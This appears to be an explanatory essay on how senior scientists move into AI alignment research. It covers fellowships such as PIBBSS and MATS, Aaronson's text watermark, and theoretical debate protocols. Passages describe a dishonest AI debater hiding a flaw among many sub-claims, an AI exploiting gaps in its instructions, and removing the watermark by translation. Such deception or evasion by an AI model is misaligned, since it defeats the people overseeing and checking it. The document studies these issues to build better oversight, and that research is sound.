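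The patent studies suggest that the newcomer has ideas and the insider decides which are worth testing. Here the newcomer did both, and the insider supplied a broad direction. That direction may still have been valuable if it kept the fellow away from subjects that nobody in alignment cares about. The organisers also selected the quotations, so they may have favoured mentors who praised a fellow's independence over mentors who complained about having to explain everything.

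Nora and Dusan thought the 2023 fellows produced better research than the first cohort and were more committed to working on AI risk afterwards. But the new fellows also averaged about three more years of research experience, wrote project reports, shared an office for six weeks and presented their work at a symposium that drew about 170 people. Any of these changes could explain the improvement. Closer mentoring is unlikely to have been the main cause, because some fellows that year had no mentor.

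### Larger moves, later cohorts and alumni

In 2024 the fellowship moved to LISA, a shared office for AI safety researchers in London, and the fellows were more senior again. Matthew Clarke came from biomedical research. He studied sparse autoencoders, tools that break down a language model's internal activity into simpler features, and found that these features tend to appear together. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, worked on the mathematics of how models learn. PIBBSS thinks he might not have moved into this area without the fellowship, and expects him to keep working with researchers in it and perhaps to supervise doctoral students.

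One mentor described a fellow's interpretability work as "a 70th percentile paper" in its field. That is a good result for a newcomer after a few months, but the mentor had helped with the paper and was judging only that one. Six of the eight mentors who gave ratings scored the outcome at least 7 out of 10, and most thought mentoring had been more useful than their typical work. Eight of nine said they were at least somewhat likely to want to mentor again. Fellows and mentors asked for more technical help with experiments and more support after the programme ended. An insider with a full-time job may not be able to provide either.

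The fellowship continued in 2025, with a new track on cooperation between AI systems. PIBBSS told applicants that a mentor would help them find their way around the field and apply what they already knew to it. The organisation then renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but kept the old name for the fellowship. The 2026 summer cohort worked in London and received a stipend of $4,000 a month plus help with housing. Another cohort of about 20 is due to work in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. Detailed reviews of outcomes seem to stop with 2024.

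PrincInt advertises 73 alumni in government, AI safety laboratories and universities. The first three cohorts had 50 fellows, and later ones have had around 20 each, so 73 is probably close to the number who had finished the programme rather than the number who got jobs in alignment, though some did. Jan Kirchner, a neuroscientist, went on to work at the AI company Anthropic, and Agustín Martinez Suñé, a computer scientist, became a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford. Daniel Herrmann, a fellow in 2022, is now an assistant professor of philosophy at the University of North Carolina.

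Gabriel Weil is closer to the kind of recruit a funder might have in mind. He was an assistant professor of law when he joined the 2023 fellowship, and he used it to work out how courts could make AI developers pay for the risks they create. His proposal included strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it wasn't careless, and punitive damages for risks too large to insure. He is still a law professor and also works with the Institute for Law & AI. He applied his existing expertise to a new question, as the most successful outsiders in Shi and Evans's data seem to have done, and didn't retrain as a machine learning researcher.

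### Colleagues, the office and the mentor

When fellows describe what helped them, they often mention the other people around them as much as their mentor. One 2023 fellow had worked seriously on research with five people they wouldn't otherwise have worked with, and felt able to send research questions to about 30 more. Another wrote most of a paper of more than 70 pages during six weeks in the Prague office. A 2024 fellow liked being among "lots of people working intensely on interesting things". Of the six former fellows PrincInt quotes on its home page, only one mentions mentors, while most of the others mention the community or the environment.

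These are a few selected quotations, not a survey of what mattered most, and fellows may have met those colleagues through a mentor. Still, the quotations suggest that a single insider gives a newcomer only limited access to a field. A newcomer who can ask a dozen people over lunch doesn't have to save up questions for a weekly meeting, and is less likely to absorb one person's opinions about what is worth doing.

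Sharing an office may not be enough to make a cohort cohesive. The 2024 fellows spent twice as long in the same place as the 2023 fellows, yet PIBBSS still listed cohort cohesion among the things it needed to improve. It had cancelled the closing retreat to save money and later regretted it.

Some mentors also had few colleagues working on alignment. One said their university had plenty of clever people but almost none in the field, so having two fellows to discuss ideas with was useful. A switcher can discuss ideas from the first week, before learning enough to contribute results.

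### How MATS selects and trains its fellows

MATS, the largest alignment fellowship, says that its advisers first choose mentors, mentors then choose fellows, and the fellows often choose specific projects. In summer 2026, MATS received about 2,200 applications and made about 120 offers (MATS, 2026). After two rounds of screening, applicants chose which research groups to apply to, and mentors ranked the applicants they wanted.

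Distance from the field counted against applicants. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* describes how the programme scored people for its experimental track:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Relevance was 1 for directly related research experience, 0.85 for experience in an adjacent area and 0.60 for a distant one. An applicant with perfect marks in everything else would score 1 if their research was directly relevant, but 0.80 if it came from a distant field. According to the analysis, these relevance weights were close to the best possible for predicting whom mentors would rank. If mentors underrate people from other fields, that bias would make the discount look accurate.

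It's also hard to tell from an application who will do well. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that qualifications, test results and reviewers' scores together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. It suggests that the fit between fellow, mentor and project explains much of the rest. That would be a reason to match fellows carefully, although the rest must also include mentors' differing standards and fellows' talents that don't show up in an application.

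MATS reports that it had 527 alumni as of spring 2026, and that about 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. One in ten had co-founded an AI safety start-up. More than 80% of fellows stay on for another 6 to 12 months with further mentoring and funding, which means many pairs last much longer than the initial ten weeks. Participants in an earlier round rated the programme 9.4 out of 10, according to MATS.

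Many MATS fellows would probably have entered the field anyway. When MATS asked its summer 2023 cohort what they might have done without the programme, half mentioned independent research and 46% mentioned studying on their own. Only 13% had a doctorate, so the results may not carry over to professors. In the same cohort, 61% of fellows attributed at least half of the programme's value to their mentor. That is a much bigger role than PIBBSS fellows usually describe, perhaps because MATS fellows are less experienced and work on questions their mentors have chosen. Researchers who already work independently may need less day-to-day guidance, even when they come from fields further from alignment.

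MATS found that 32 of the 123 alumni who replied to a 2025 survey credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Alumni who had done well were probably more likely to reply, but the answers suggest that mentors help partly by vouching for people, as the referees in the study of PhD applicants may have done.

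*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, a MATS report based on 31 interviews in 2024, distinguishes three types of contributor to the field. Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing line of research, Connectors link theory and experiment to open up new lines, and Amplifiers are good at managing people and projects. A senior scientist whom a funder recruits for new ideas is a potential Connector. According to the report, it is nearly impossible to hire Connectors from outside the field, because the best preparation for reasoning about AI safety is to spend a long time doing it, preferably with experts, who have little time to spare.

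MATS is better suited to Iterators because its fellows start with ten-week projects and have to appeal to mentors who already have research plans. PIBBSS leaves more room for Connectors because it builds each project around the fellow's own expertise, though three months is a short time to develop a new research direction. Most organisations in the 2024 interviews weren't looking for Connectors, but would make an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of influential ideas. One reader objected that asking existing organisations whether they want Connectors is like asking companies how many chief executives they want.

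After 23 more interviews in late 2025, MATS reported that most of the technical organisations it spoke to expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experimental work.

### The shortage of mentors

The 2025 interviews also showed that organisations had too few senior people who could supervise others, and that each mentor could take on only a few newcomers before their supervision got worse. So organisations hired people who needed hardly any help and relied heavily on recommendations from researchers they trusted. Three months was often too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently or only did well under close supervision.

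PIBBSS had faced the same problem in 2022. It considered giving fellows more help from organisers and from each other, or pairing them with junior AI researchers instead of senior ones. The last option might suit an accomplished scientist, who already knows how to choose a problem and supervise a project but may not know how to train a neural network. A doctoral student in machine learning could teach that, but would know less than a senior researcher about which alignment ideas had already failed.

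A Cape Town fellowship that built on PIBBSS's methods and ended in April 2026 divided the work differently. Its ten fellows had mentors from places such as Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as well as research managers who helped with projects and careers, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. Managers can take over tasks that don't need an expert, which leaves mentors more time for those that do.

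Newcomers can make up for the time spent mentoring them if some later become mentors themselves. As a hypothetical example, suppose a mentor spends two hours a week for 12 weeks on each fellow, or 24 hours in total. If one fellow in ten goes on to mentor others, each new mentor takes 240 hours of mentoring to produce and must take on ten fellows to make up for it. If half of a group of senior scientists went on to mentor, each new mentor would take 48 hours and make up for it with their second fellow. Experience of supervising people might therefore justify giving a senior switcher some of an insider's time, though the calculation fails if the scientist goes back to their old field after the summer.

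### Routes for mid-career entrants

A three-month fellowship on a few thousand dollars a month is easier to take for a postdoctoral researcher than for someone with a family and a permanent job. Several organisations now run programmes for older entrants, but most offer advice or introductions instead of a joint project. Successif, a non-profit that advises professionals with at least five years' experience, ran a workshop called *Career Transition Strategies*. Lateral Workshop planned three days in Berkeley in September 2026 for mid-career and senior people to meet researchers and see where they might fit. It sought people with backgrounds such as experience managing large organisations, contacts in Washington and knowledge of cybersecurity, so it wasn't aimed mainly at scientists.

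Lateral Workshop received more than 700 applications for its first cohort. Jacob writes in *Lateral Workshop Applications* that the organisers expanded the event but still rejected most applicants, including some they would have liked to accept. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 13 professionals who had an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as law, technology and operations. They described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made.

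A few fellowships pair experienced newcomers with alignment researchers. Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, pays senior fellows more and gives all fellows separate weekly meetings with a mentor and a research manager. OpenAI (2026) opened a safety fellowship to outside researchers, engineers and practitioners that runs for nearly five months, from September 2026 to February 2027.

Longer posts may suit scientists better. PrincInt supports some established researchers for 6 to 12 months, at $6,000 to $10,000 a month. It has also advertised two-year postdoctoral positions with the Fields Institute in Toronto, in which mathematicians and AI safety researchers guide fellows' work on the mathematics of interpretability. This resembles the dual mentoring that helped physicists enter biology. Ryan Kidd, answering questions on behalf of MATS, said it wanted to start a one- to two-year residency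 for senior researchers. That would give a switcher and an insider time to finish a substantial project together, and give others in the field longer to see whether the switcher intended to stay.

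## Senior scientists who have moved into alignment research

Scott Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who studies what quantum computers can and can't do. In 2022 he took leave to work on alignment at OpenAI, where he stayed for two years. This was something like a long residency, well before MATS proposed one. Enough is on record about him and a few other senior scientists to tell who helped them, who chose their problems and what came of the move.

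### Scott Aaronson at OpenAI

Aaronson recalled in *OpenAI!* (June 2022) that readers of his blog had asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He replied that money wasn't the main thing. He needed a technical question, even a small one, that he might be able to answer and had an unusual angle on. He said he had an "absolutely terrible track record" of working on subjects just because he felt he should. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, read the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious.

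Aaronson expected to work with Leike and with John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's leading researchers. He also had guidance from another insider, Paul Christiano, a former student of his at MIT who had left quantum computing for alignment. The safety researchers he met were more eager than he was to apply complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. But he worked mostly from home in Texas and kept 30% of his time for quantum computing.

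Scott Aaronson joined OpenAI without a problem to work on. After a week of meetings he had three candidates: how to learn when a single wrong query could be fatal, what counts as an explanation of a neural network's output, and how a weak agent can check the work of a stronger one. The alignment team was most excited about the third, but his best-known result from OpenAI is a way to watermark a language model's text so that the company can recognise it later.

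### How the watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's scheme replaces the random choice with numbers that look random but come from a secret key. In 2023 he explained it to Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk. The key turns each candidate token, together with the four tokens before it, into a number r between 0 and 1. If the model gives the candidate probability p, the software picks the candidate with the highest value of

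r^(1/p)

For example, the model might give "hill" a probability of 0.75 and "road" 0.25, while the key gives them 0.6 and 0.8. "Hill" then scores 0.6^(4/3), or about 0.51, and "road" scores 0.8^4, or about 0.41, so the software writes "hill". If the key had given "road" 0.9, "road" would have scored about 0.66 and the software would have written it instead.

To anyone without the key, each token still appears with its usual probability, so the text gets no worse. The token with the highest r^(1/p) also has the lowest −ln(r)/p, which behaves like the wait for a bus that comes at random, p times an hour on average. If each token is a bus line, the chance that its bus arrives first is its share of all the buses, which is p.

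To test a text, OpenAI would compute r for each token and add up the values of ln(1/(1 − r)). Ordinary text averages 1 per token, but watermarked text scores higher because the software favoured tokens with a high r. If the model always chose between two equally likely tokens, the average would be 1.5. A hundred tokens would then score about 150 instead of 100, five standard deviations above ordinary text. The method needs more text when the model has less choice, and it hardly works on a list of prime numbers.

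Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had himself come from neuroscience, built a prototype of the watermark at OpenAI, and Aaronson said it seemed to work very well. OpenAI never released it, partly for fear that customers would dislike the idea and leave. Aaronson says in *Theory and AI Alignment* that Google DeepMind has deployed something extremely similar. Anyone can still remove the watermark by having the model write in French and translating the result.

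The watermark met the condition Aaronson had set before he joined, because it was a clean problem that his background could help him solve. He told Filan he liked being able to prove things about it without understanding what the language model was doing. That probably helped him get a result within months, but it also limits what the result can contribute to alignment, where researchers mostly want to know what the model is doing. Some of his alignment colleagues told him they cared about superintelligence, not about students cheating on essays.

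### Aaronson's work since OpenAI

Aaronson had planned to return to quantum computing full time after a year at OpenAI. He stayed for two, then won a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, to build a group in Austin that applies theoretical computer science to alignment. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, based on a talk he gave in October 2025, he said that progress in the field had been almost entirely empirical. He still had no "systematic answer" to what theorists could contribute, only a collection of problems on which theory had helped or might help. He asked alignment researchers to send him more problems and offered his group as a sort of consultancy.

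Some of the best problems in his collection came from insiders. Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, had asked about a neural network with n outputs and 2n inputs, each of them 0 or 1. If the network's weights are random, each output is about as likely to be negative as positive, so a given input makes all n outputs negative with probability about 1/2^n. Since there are 2^(2n) possible inputs, about 2^n of them should make every output negative. When n is 10, that is about a thousand inputs out of a million. It would be an enormous coincidence for a network to have no such input, and Christiano conjectured that whenever this happens, there is a short explanation for it that someone could check. If so, people might be able to verify that a network never does some dangerous thing without trying every input.

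Aaronson doubts the conjecture. He and John Dunbar, an undergraduate, have not settled it, but they worked out for which kinds of network the question makes sense. In some networks with random weights, nearly every input gives the same output, so there is nothing to explain. They showed that very wide networks avoid this only if the function that each artificial neuron computes averages zero over random inputs. The most common such function does not average zero, but subtracting a constant from it fixes this.

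This is a modest result, but it is more central to alignment than the watermark. It also took little of Christiano's time once he had stated the problem precisely.

### Writing problems down for other fields

A day before Aaronson's talk, Geoffrey Irving gave the keynote at an alignment conference organised by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where he was chief scientist. Edmund Lau wrote it up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. Irving argued that people had put only a few thousand person-years into alignment, mostly on a handful of approaches. In theoretical computer science, a single idea has often made an impossibly hard problem easy. A field that has tried few approaches may therefore have more such ideas left to find.

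Irving said that vague concepts put academics off and well-posed problems attract them. He wanted insiders to restate alignment problems in the language of each discipline and say what each version captures and misses. This could reach many more people than one-to-one pairing. In the prize contests, firms described a problem and judged the answers, whereas Irving wanted somebody to fit the solutions together. For example, some methods train a model by judging its outputs alone, and the model may learn a shortcut that the judge doesn't notice. Methods that look inside the model might catch the shortcut, but they still need somebody to say which behaviour is good. Partial success with each kind of method might therefore be enough when they are used together.

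Translating alignment problems into mathematics is hard in itself. Aaronson pointed out that the great theorems about checking a powerful but untrustworthy prover assume that somebody has already stated the claim mathematically. He suggested that stating a claim such as "this AI will be nice" might be 90% of the problem. If so, an outsider who has only the written problem statement depends on insiders for the hardest part.

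AISI had already begun applying the idea through the Alignment Project, a fund it launched in July 2025 with a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, a copy of the funding call, lists priorities by discipline, including cryptography, computational complexity, game theory and probability. The fund received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and made 60 grants, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It had £27 million available, or about £450,000 per project.

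Some grantees fit the description of a senior field switcher. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information shape behaviour. They plan to apply this work to AI systems, including the question of what a system should remember or deliberately forget. The physicist Eva Silverstein and her Stanford colleague Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which they hope will help steer models towards safer behaviour. According to Stanford MS&E, Ben Van Roy, also at Stanford, will build a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system. But some of the 60 grants went to grantees who already worked on AI safety, such as the non-profit LawZero.

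Insiders help the grantees, although less closely than a co-author would. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that each shortlisted applicant spent four weeks improving the proposal with a "Research Sponsor". A panel that didn't include the sponsor then assessed it, which is sensible because sponsors might find it hard to judge proposals they had helped to shape. After the award, the sponsor's involvement depends on the project. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* offers grantees an experienced alignment researcher "to bounce ideas off", and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promises continuing mentorship from AISI's scientists.

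It is too early to judge the results. AISI announced the grants in February 2026, and at least one, to three researchers at the ELLIS Institute (2026), lasts two years. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that insiders on AISI's alignment team, including Irving, had left in June to help start a non-profit research organisation. AISI said in February that a second round of grants would open in the summer, but it now says on its website that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. The departures and the change of plan may be unrelated, but when a grantee's sponsor leaves, a replacement would have to rebuild the sponsor's knowledge of the project.

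### Complexity theorists and AI debate

Irving's research is a closer example of pairing. In 2018 he, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judges. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, the other picks one to attack, and they repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for the human to check.

The method fails if the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the flaw. In 2020 Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, described how this can happen. A dishonest debater might say that a very large number is prime, divide all the smaller numbers into ranges, and claim that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime. But finding a factor could take longer than the age of the universe, so the honest debater doesn't know which range to challenge.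 Alignment researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues offered a way to stop a debater from gaining by hiding a flaw among many smaller claims. The first debater, Alice, still breaks up the main claim, but the second, Bob, no longer has to find the flaw and only estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true. Alice then has to pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and she earns more the further off it is. If she has hidden one false claim among 20 and neither of them can tell which it is, Bob can give each claim a 5% chance of being false. Alice can't reliably pick out the false one, so she gains little from hiding it.

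The method works only for arguments that are *stable*, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion. The original paper, by Irving and two researchers at Google DeepMind, defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen of Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin found and fixed the error, and are co-authors of the July 2026 version. Aaronson's grant supports Li.

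In October 2026 the three theorists and Jonah Brown-Cohen, one of the original authors, published a better protocol. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. If there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support the claim, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them for the claim to be false. Bob can then pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of catching her. But if Alice says that 50 papers support the claim, it is false if she is wrong about just one, and Bob's chance may be only one in 50.

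The new protocol lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by a number ρ, which is about 4 when Alice cites 66 papers and 50 when she cites 50. If a debate goes through d rounds of breaking up claims and each step has a sensitivity of at most ρ, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least

1/ρ^d

With three rounds and a ρ of 4, the chance of catching Alice in one repetition is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions would give a 95% chance of catching her. Checking every claim at the bottom would take 99³ checks, or about 970,000. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only use human judgements and has no information about how people reach them.

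Insiders chose the problem and found the main obstacle. The theorists corrected the insiders' mistake and then improved the method together with one of the insiders. The measure of sensitivity comes from the theorists' own field and is essentially the same as one Aaronson defined in 2008. In 2022, OpenAI's alignment team hoped he would work on debate. Four years later, someone he funded did so with the help of his 2008 idea.

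The case is limited evidence about switchers. The three theorists may have worked on alignment before, and nobody has published an account of how the collaboration came about. The results also concern idealised debaters, not language models. But the history fits Irving's view that a precise problem attracts experts. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) links a central open question in complexity theory to how much of a debate a judge has to read, which gives theorists a reason to study debate even if they don't care about alignment.

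### Adam Shai, Paul Riechers and Daniel Murfet

Adam Shai was a neuroscientist with more than ten years of research experience, most recently at Stanford, when he became a research affiliate of PIBBSS. He and Paul Riechers, a physicist, applied computational mechanics to language models. This theory describes what an observer has to keep track of to predict a sequence as well as possible.

For instance, a hidden machine might be in one of two states. It prints a 1 with probability 90% in state A and 50% in state B. An observer who thinks the states equally likely and then sees a 1 should raise the probability of A to 0.45/0.70, or about 64%. With three hidden states, the observer's beliefs correspond to a point in a triangle, and the points that different sequences lead to can form a fractal. In 2024 Shai, Riechers and three co-authors trained a small language model only to predict the next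 symbol in sequences from a machine of this kind, and found the same fractal in the model's internal activity.

Two of the five authors were insiders, though the scientific idea seems to have come from outside the field. Lucas Teixeira managed research at PIBBSS and had worked at an alignment company. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student in computer science, advised PIBBSS and had helped bring Riechers into the field, according to PIBBSS. The author list doesn't show how much each person contributed. PIBBSS also says that it pairs theorists with experienced machine learning engineers because many senior theorists have never run machine learning experiments.

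Shai called PIBBSS "probably my best research experience so far", though the remark appears in a fundraising appeal. He founded a research organisation, Simplex, to continue the work, and PIBBSS reported that he would soon mentor newcomers at MATS. He had therefore gone from switcher to insider within a few years. The field needs people to make this move because it has too few mentors.

Gietelink Oldenziel also recruited Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics. Murfet applies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn from data, and became head of research at Timaeus, an organisation built around that approach. In 2026 he joined Irving in founding the new non-profit, which they first named Sequent and later renamed Resolution. Its founders describe Murfet's programme as one of the few in alignment that connect pure theory to models with billions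 of parameters.

In both cases, an insider who was junior by academic standards found the senior scientist and saw how an existing theory might apply to AI. Neither Shai nor Murfet began by joining an established alignment researcher's project. A scientist with a powerful theory and no way into the field may benefit more from an insider who can recognise a connection and make introductions than from one with a long list of publications. Fernando Rosas, a complexity scientist with more than 125 papers, told PIBBSS that he had no idea how to start until he attended one of its retreats.

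### The missing failures

We can't tell from these cases, or from Delbrück's, how often such moves succeed, because a professor who spent a year on alignment and made no progress would probably leave no record of it. Aaronson's time at OpenAI is the closest to a disappointment among these cases, but it still produced a clever scheme that another company adopted.

The cases also can't show how much the insiders mattered, because all of these scientists worked with them. Aaronson might have devised the watermark alone in Texas, and Shai and Riechers might have published the same result without PIBBSS.

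Most of the accounts come from people with something at stake. PIBBSS was raising money, and Resolution's founders were recruiting staff. Aaronson is unusually frank about what he hasn't achieved, but he had signed a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI.

The verdict also depends on when it is made. When Aaronson's leave ended in 2024, the visible result was an unused watermark. By late 2026, the results also included a research group and a contribution to debate research by a researcher he funds. In 2025, an observer would have counted prover-estimator debate as a success for the researchers who introduced it, without knowing that the main theorem contained an error.

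### Does alignment have insiders worth deferring to?

Experienced alignment researchers can save newcomers from known dead ends. PIBBSS says it quickly corrects what would otherwise be "misguided ideas" from people new to the field. For example, a complexity theorist who had read only the 2018 paper on debate might spend a year on a protocol that assumes an honest debater can always find the flaw in an argument. An insider could have used the example of the large number to explain the obfuscated arguments problem in ten minutes. Resolution's founders think that good research judgement comes from long experience alongside experts, and the MATS report on talent makes the same point.

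Others doubt that a field this young has much reliable experience to pass on. Aaronson told Filan that scientists need either a clear mathematical theory or data, because something outside themselves has to show them when they are wrong. He thought alignment researchers had neither for decades, and he stayed out of the field until they could test their ideas on systems such as GPT-3. If he is right, years in the field are a poor guide to judgement, since someone may have spent ten of them developing arguments they had no way to check.

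Insiders also disagree about which paths are dead ends. Irving described two possibilities in his talk. One is that a capable AI system will exploit any gap in its instructions, which makes partial solutions dangerous. The other is that researchers only need to get a system close enough to good behaviour for further training to get it the rest of the way, in which case partial solutions add up. Nobody knows which is true, so a newcomer could hear from one mentor that a project is promising and from another that it is harmful. Resolution's founders believe that safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. A theorist who joined one of those companies might conclude that theory was a dead end just because few people there worked on it.

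Writing problems down doesn't entirely solve this, because insiders do the writing. UK AISI deliberately focused *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated, but acknowledged that it described some areas in much more detail than others, largely because its own teams and collaborators had worked on them. Debate, Irving's speciality, was one of the areas covered in more detail.

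The history of debate suggests that newcomers should treat advice differently depending on how easily they can check it. The insiders were right that dishonest debaters can hide a flaw and wrong about how to define stability, but an outside theorist could check the mathematics of both claims without trusting anyone. Such advice is worth having even from insiders whose general judgement is doubtful, and senior scientists are better placed than students to check it. An insider's feeling that a whole approach is hopeless is much harder to check. A newcomer might reasonably ask what the insider tried, and how they know that the idea was at fault rather than their execution of it.

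Resolution's founders think science advances fastest when talented people work in the same building and talk often, which is closer to pairing than to the written problems Irving recommended eight months earlier. They also want to keep different approaches alive, so they plan to let a handful of research directors each control their own topics and hiring. This should stop any one view from taking over the organisation, but a scientist who joins a director's division will still learn mostly from the people that director has chosen.
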